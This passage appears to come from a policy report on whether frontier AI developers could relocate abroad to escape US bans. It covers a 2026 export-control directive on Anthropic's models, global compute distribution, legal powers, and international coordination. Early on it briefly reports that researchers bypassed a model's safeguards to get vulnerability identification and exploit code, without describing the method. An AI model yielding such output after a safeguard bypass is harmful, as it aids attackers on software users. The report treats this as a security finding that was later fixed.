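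The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same. It considered the directive a mistake but obeyed it, and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against it, according to Fortune (2026).

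The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government research. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

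The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive applied inside the United States because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. A French engineer in San Francisco lost the right to use the model, just as a British engineer in London did. American laboratories employ so many foreign researchers that a permanent order like this would seriously disrupt their work.

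The table compares how quickly the government imposed each measure with how long it lasted.

| Measure | Imposed | What happened next | How long it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on federal use | 27 February | Lin blocked it on 26 March | 27 days |
| First supply-chain designation | 3 March | Lin blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful in August | 23 days |
| Second supply-chain designation | 3 March | Appeals court upheld it on 25 September | More than eight months |
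| Export-control directive | 12 June | Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June | 18 days |

The directive took a few hours to shut down these models, and no developer could move its researchers and computing abroad that quickly. A company that waited for such an order before leaving would be too late, at least for the models the order named.

However, the directive took effect quickly only because Anthropic cooperated. Anthropic controlled access to the models and its leaders worked in the United States, so officials needed only to send a letter. If the leaders and copies of the models had already been in a country unwilling to help the US government, they could have ignored the directive. The directive restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

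Anthropic's executives had a personal reason to obey the directive, because wilful violations of export controls can lead to prison. The directive was therefore the closest thing in the conflict to the kind of criminal liability that AI bills propose. Anthropic complied that evening and negotiated, but it could reasonably expect to get the models back, unlike a company facing a permanent ban.

### What Anthropic did about its future in America

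Anthropic continued with its plan to sell shares in the United States. It confidentially submitted a draft registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), about three months after the supply-chain designation. The export-control directive came 11 days later, but Anthropic still published its prospectus in October. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company intends to list on Nasdaq.

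Listing there will require Amodei and Anthropic's finance chief to sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, which will increase their personal exposure to American criminal law in the same year that the president threatened their company with prosecution. Like the chief executive of Flutter, they evidently think access to American investors is worth the risk.

A prospectus is better evidence of a company's expectations than a lobbying letter, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Zhou reports that it also warned of displacement, in that stricter AI rules in the West could let competitors in less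 regulated places develop faster.

Anthropic also committed to spending enormous sums on computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the October prospectus at roughly $800 billion. Fortune's November report on the company's third quarter, citing a securities filing of 2 November, gives about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Under one of the contracts, Anthropic will reportedly pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 (The State of AI). The totals do not show where all the chips will be, but a company that expected to leave the United States soon would be reckless to owe so much to American suppliers.

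Anthropic is also expanding abroad without cutting back at home. It opened an office in Seoul in the second half of June, around the time of the directive, and has since signed the 13-year San Francisco lease.

### The argument that AI companies should move

The conflict gives AI companies a reason to consider moving even if they don't fear prison. The US administration disliked Anthropic's contract terms and tried to cut the company off from a large part of the economy. Less than four months later, officials shut down its best product with a letter that barely explained why. A developer that wants to set its own limits on military use might conclude that it would be safer in a country where ministers have less power to take such actions, or are less inclined to use it.

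This argument has some force for a new company choosing where to start, but less for Anthropic. Moving some staff to London would not have helped in June, because the directive covered foreigners everywhere. To escape such orders, Anthropic would have had to move its models, leaders and computing out of American reach beforehand, and the government might have blocked the attempt. Britain could also make its own demands once a leading developer was on its territory. Anthropic thinks a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected in June to the lack of a fair and transparent legal process.

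### How much Anthropic's decision to stay can show

Anthropic's behaviour is good evidence that a hostile government is not enough to make a leading developer leave. It is much weaker evidence about a criminal ban on AI development, because Anthropic could continue its main business throughout the conflict. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter on average. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Its revenue was much lower when the dispute began, but it could still afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

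Anthropic also had a reason to wait because, within a month of Trump's order, a judge had blocked the measures that threatened the company most. Judges can strike down retaliation against one critic more easily than a law Congress has passed for a whole industry. A developer facing such a law might fight it in court but would have less reason to expect an early victory.

Parts of the government also still wanted to work with Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss using an earlier Mythos model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. After Lin's August ruling, Anthropic said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A company has little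 reason to move abroad if it can challenge one part of the government in court while still selling to another.

The conflict was also short compared with the years it would take to rebuild a frontier developer abroad. Anthropic may have concluded that the hostility would end before it could finish moving, since presidents leave office and ministers can change their minds. A permanent criminal law would make waiting much less attractive. The second designation is the longest-lasting measure so far, and Anthropic has responded by again petitioning an American court.

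## What a frontier AI developer would have to move

To be out of reach of orders like the June 2026 directive, a frontier developer would have to move its leaders, models and computing abroad, and none has tried. The table shows roughly how long each part of the business would take to move without interference, and lists who could interfere.

| Part of the business | Time needed | Who could stop or slow the move |
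|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Minutes or hours | Commerce Department, if it acted first |
| Willing staff | Weeks or months | Mainly the host country's visa office |
| Foreign customers | None, since they buy over the internet | Their own governments |
| Cash | Days | Treasury Department and banks |
| New financing and computing contracts | Months or years | Investors and suppliers |
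| Chips already in American data centres | Months | The chips' owners and the Commerce Department |
| A new one-gigawatt data centre | One to four years | Chip suppliers, the Commerce Department and the host's power companies |

### Chips, data centres and power

Compute would be the hardest part to move, because most of it is in one country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip, so those other countries have roughly three million.

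A developer that moved abroad could not count on all of those. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is in their foreign data centres, so a developer that moved to Dublin and rented from Amazon there would rely on a company that American prosecutors could charge.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes. Anthropic, for example, could not ship Amazon's or Google's chips abroad without those companies' consent. Google and Meta own their chips, but each has a huge American business to lose.

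A developer could instead build new data centers abroad. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a site usually opens with only part of its planned power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch's timelines for gigawatt sites run from just over a year to about 3.6 years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few countries have that much spare power in one place. The builders in Epoch's data were also working in the United States, with the government's support and priority access to Nvidia's chips. A developer that left to avoid American law would have neither, although a rich host government could help it with land and permits.

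### How far behind a developer would fall

Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose a developer's rivals double their compute at that rate, while its own stands still for the 24 months it takes to build a new site. The rivals' advantage grows by a factor of

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3.

If the site took only 13 months, the factor would be 2.7. If it took 3.6 years, it would be about 28.

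The total compute a company can use is a better measure than sales of new chips, but it has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI found that the world's compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which is a factor of 6.8 over two years at the same rate. It also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's, so a developer whose compute stayed the same would probably be more than 6.8-fold further behind them after two years.

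The new site would also be smaller relative to the largest AI data centres by the time it opened. One gigawatt would roughly match the largest one operating today, but the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the largest site in two years would be about five times as big.

This would ruin a company that left while its competitors stayed. It matters less under a national ban, because the other American developers would also have to stop the forbidden work. The company abroad would then be competing with Chinese developers and any other exiles, who have far less compute. The calculation therefore applies more strongly to a company that leaves over its own dispute, as Anthropic might have done, than to one that leaves because of a law that binds the whole industry.

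A developer that moved abroad might also avoid a complete standstill. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a rich newcomer could try to outbid the current users of capacity abroad. It would have to find an owner willing to defy the US government.

### Money, contracts and customers

According to Epoch, AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Few investors outside the United States could finance even one frontier developer for long. Gulf sovereign wealth funds are the most likely exception. A developer such as Anthropic also has large spending commitments that run for years, and moving its headquarters would not cancel them. A ban on frontier development might excuse it from some contracts, but probably not from those for computing capacity that still had a lawful use, such as running permitted models.

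Foreign customers would be the easiest to keep, since a business in Lyon can use a model from any data centre with a decent connection. But if the company lost its American customers, it would be trying to raise more money than before from fewer investors, with less income.

### The argument that the government would block a departure

Anders Woodruff makes the most detailed case against the flight claim in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. To escape American leverage altogether, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because the government could still enforce its rules through American cloud providers if the company kept renting from them.

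A frontier developer could not move abroad secretly, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to know. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need millions. Once officials noticed, the president could use export controls to stop the chips and emergency economic powers to stop the money, without asking Congress for either. Banks, shipping companies and cloud providers that helped would face penalties.

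A desperate company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Woodruff thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its chips and its American investors, and any international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would refuse it as a customer, so it might struggle even to pay salaries.

Finally, Woodruff expects the president to come under great pressure to stop a frontier developer from leaving, and compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and Democrats have used similar language. Woodruff expects Washington to block moves to allied countries too, since it has pressed allies before over chip exports to China and trade with Iran.

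One objection is that the same administration has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and the Gulf, so it doesn't always put control of the technology before business. Woodruff replies that chip exports keep the profits and jobs in the United States, make other countries depend on American companies, and can stop later if policy changes, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. This seems right as an account of American interests, but governments don't always act on their interests, and enforcement can change with the president. The founders of BitMEX and Binance pleaded guilty and were pardoned within a few years. An administration that disliked a ban it had inherited might not try to stop a developer from leaving.

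If the argument holds, companies also lose a bargaining tool, because a government has no reason to make concessions to a company that can't leave.

### What the statutes allow

Woodruff is largely right about the law on chips. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. Sending a chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner doesn't change. Even without a new law from Congress, executives who wilfully broke this Act or the emergency powers law, or tried to, would risk up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under the Sanders-Casar bill.

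However, current rules restrict chip exports only to some countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences to send advanced chips to three groups of countries, which include China and the Gulf states, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It does not cover Britain, France or Canada, so a company could apparently ship chips to London now without a licence. Commerce could quickly close that gap by sending the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would have to notice the move in time.

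American rules can also cover chips made abroad with American equipment or software. In 2020 the United States used these rules to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes almost every leading AI chip. A developer in Paris could not avoid an American order by buying directly from Taiwan.

The emergency powers are less certain. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must first declare a threat that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A California company that decides to move abroad doesn't fit that description well, though the government could point to the foreign state that would gain control of the technology. The Act then allows the president to block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. A payment to a new subsidiary in Dubai would qualify, but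 an American company's ordinary bank account might not. American companies also have constitutional protections. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing an Oregon charity's assets without a warrant.

The Act has exceptions for travel and for "informational materials", so the president could not use it to stop researchers from flying to Paris. A court has also ruled against the tariffs that President Trump imposed under it. Woodruff considers that ruling very different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions. The distinction is fair, since the Act was written to block transactions.

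Woodruff's claim that moving a company's intellectual property "would be illegal" is the weakest of the legal points, at least for model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A year later GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the rule was still legally in force, but *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Commerce has now formally repealed it. No other general control on exporting weights seems to have replaced it.

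Commerce could still act against one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce's June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the two models or giving foreigners access to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone send a prompt over the internet "releases" a model's technology, since the user never sees the weights, but it accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably does. An order that only barred a developer from sending its weights to a new foreign subsidiary would avoid the most doubtful part of the June letter.

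Such an order might come too late. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be copied in less than half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second. A developer that expected trouble could have copies in several countries before US officials had drafted an order. Unless an existing order covered the model, the developer might not have broken any export law.

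Staff are even harder to control. The 2018 Act covers some activities of Americans abroad, but mostly weapons work and help for foreign military and intelligence services. Commerce used this power for its 2022 rule on chip engineers in China. Applying it to an American training a commercial model in Paris would be a stretch, so Congress would probably have to pass something like Senator Hawley's bill.

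### Ways round the controls

A developer could try to move its headquarters and staff to London and keep renting its compute from data centres in Texas. Foreign companies routinely rent American compute, and a British company can still do so because the November rule on remote access is aimed at customers from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it was closing a way around the limits on shipping chips.

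This would work well for a company that wanted British courts or more distance from an unfriendly president, but it would not avoid a ban on development, because the training would still take place in Texas. The government could also make the cloud provider enforce the law. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the billing and technical data that providers already collect would probably let them recognise a large training run and measure how much compute it used. A provider could then cut the customer off. It could not easily tell what the model was learning without access to the customer's code and data, so this kind of enforcement would suit a compute threshold better than a ban on particular capabilities.

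Staff could also resign and join a foreign company, or start one. Woodruff concedes that American controls probably would not stop people from leaving with their own money, but thinks they would not remember enough to compete with the companies they had left. Mistral is a reasonable test of this. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and the US government did not try to stop them. It has become Europe's best-known AI developer but has not caught up with the leading American companies, though that may be due more to its compute and funding than to what its founders knew.

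A group that also took the model weights would start much closer to the frontier. Taking them without the employer's consent would be theft of trade secrets, for which many countries would extradite. If the employer had arranged the transfer, the group would have a finished model and a good idea of how to make the next one, but it would still have nowhere to train it.

### Placing new sites and hires abroad

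The slower route is to leave existing data centres where they are and put new ones abroad. The industry is growing so fast that this could quickly change where a company's compute is located. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, about 85% of what it has in two years will be capacity it doesn't have today. A developer that put every new site abroad could therefore have most of its compute outside the United States by then. If it put half of the new capacity abroad, the foreign share would reach about 43%.

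The Diffusion Rule would have limited a gradual departure. It required large American companies that wanted general permission to build abroad to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Its repeal removed the rule best suited to stopping such a departure.

The remaining control is over individual destinations, and the Gulf projects show how it works. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that may eventually reach five gigawatts. In return the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the Emirati ones. That November the department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met its security and reporting conditions.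 That many chips would fill only a small part of a one-gigawatt site, so both companies would have to keep asking for more.

A developer could hardly use such a site to escape an American ban, because the operators would be American companies with American executives, and the Commerce Department could block further chip shipments. But the department could not easily take back the chips already there, and a host country willing to seize the site and run it without American help could use them for several years.

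The November rule gives American companies another reason to keep their headquarters at home. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, it exempts customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States from the licence requirement, although suppliers have to report the sales. An American developer can therefore put chips in Singapore fairly freely, but would need a licence for the same chips if it moved its headquarters there.

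Location also carries risks. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Even in 2031, the United States will probably still have most of the world's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes shares of about 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for all other countries outside the United States, which leaves almost 70% for the United States.

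Hiring abroad is easier, because most of the large developers already have foreign research offices and can expand them without a licence. Woodruff expects that even a gradual shift of staff and data centres would provoke a backlash in Washington. That might happen if people could distinguish the shift from ordinary growth, but a company that opens offices in London and Seoul and rents data-centre capacity in Norway looks like any successful multinational. By the time its purpose was clear, it might have a working organisation abroad. Gradual expansion is the most plausible way for an American developer to leave, but it would have to start years before the ban.

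### Growth at Chinese and other foreign rivals

These obstacles don't apply to displacement, because a foreign rival has nothing to move and only needs to keep working while American developers stop.

Chinese developers are the obvious candidates, but they are much further behind in compute than in model quality. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have less to spend on catching up.

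Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, however, Epoch AI considers smuggling unlikely to supply the millions that China would need to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies. Chinese companies could also rent compute in third countries, which, according to Epoch AI, American rules generally permitted as recently as April. The November rule now requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with "significant" compute.

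Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer sends an existing model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this to its models, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. If so, the current gap is a poor guide to what would happen after an American ban, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy and would have to find out for themselves what works, with a fraction of the compute.

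The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but if China's stock grew 2.6 times a year, like the world's, it would match the present American total in about two years. Export controls should delay this. An American ban on frontier development could weaken those controls, because American developers would need fewer chips for frontier training, and Nvidia would have more to sell and a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell them abroad. Without tight controls, a country that banned frontier development could end up supplying its foreign rivals with chips.

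So after an American ban, Chinese developers would probably still go beyond today's frontier, but only after a few years. Other countries are further behind. Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have money and some good researchers, but they buy their chips from the same suppliers and would depend on American permission to expand.

### Why Britain would find it harder

Britain has almost none of the things that would keep a developer from leaving the United States. Stanford counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and a model that researchers design in London may well be trained in Iowa. A British government that banned the work could not stop it by controlling chip exports, because the chips are outside Britain.

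Google DeepMind could respond by giving the project to its California staff. An American company already holds the weights and the money, and the London researchers could ask for transfers. In the condition for when leaving is worthwhile, M is therefore small. The chance of punishment after leaving, p(away), is also close to zero as long as the same work is legal in California, because an American court would find no dual criminality. A British team would be moving to the best place in the world to train models, whereas an American developer would have to leave it.

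Britain also has fewer customers to deny developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, warn that this could leave it open to "regulatory flight", meaning that companies might stop serving Britain, as Meta stopped carrying news in Canada. The European Union has a better chance of changing what companies do worldwide, because its market is too large to give up. They advise Britain to build on commitments that developers have already made and on the EU's rules for the most powerful models, so that staying adds little burden. That is good advice for safety duties, but it would not help with a ban, because no developer has committed to stopping.

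Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block transfers of sensitive technology as well as takeovers of companies. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm. They might use the same power to block the transfer of a British-made model, but a court would ask how an American parent's access to its own subsidiary's work threatened national security. Ministers could do little to stop researchers from taking their knowledge abroad.

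A British ban would still apply to people who stayed, and many would stay, since few people emigrate because of one project. It could slow Google DeepMind for a year or two by breaking up experienced teams. Britain would bear most of the losses, and the ban would reduce risk only slightly if developers in California took over the work.

A country's role in the chip supply chain also matters, not just its size. Taiwan is smaller than Britain and hosts no leading AI developer, but no one can equip a frontier data centre on any scale without TSMC. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Either government could do more to stop frontier training in a third country than Britain could do to stop it in Britain.

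### What coordinated laws would change

Heim and colleagues conclude that oversight through cloud providers depends on several countries adopting it, because otherwise AI work could move to places with weaker rules. If Britain and the United States passed the same ban, Google could not move the London project to California, and an engineer who tried could face extradition. But bans in those two countries would not be enough to prevent a move to the Emirates or Singapore.

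Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using access to chips to persuade the remaining countries to take part. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an international agency would check that it was doing so properly. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. The data-centre moratorium before the Senate is similar, but the United States alone would decide which countries' safeguards were good enough.

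This could work with only a few members. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together deny a permissive country nearly all the new chips it would need. A developer that moved there would have to rely on the chips already installed, which every year would be fewer and older compared with those in the country it had left.

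China is the main exception, since it has its own chipmakers and about a tenth of the world's compute. An agreement without China could keep American and European developers from fleeing, but AI development would still shift to China as fast as Huawei and smugglers could supply chips. The members might also cheat, or disagree about who was still allowed to build what. Belfield thinks these institutions could take years or decades to build.

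The approach also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if algorithms became far more efficient, or if developers learned to train models across many small sites. The fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-2, which Leahy and Alfour cite, suggests how far chip requirements could fall. If a dangerous system eventually needed only a few thousand chips, a developer could hide them in almost any country, and export controls on new chips would do little to stop it.
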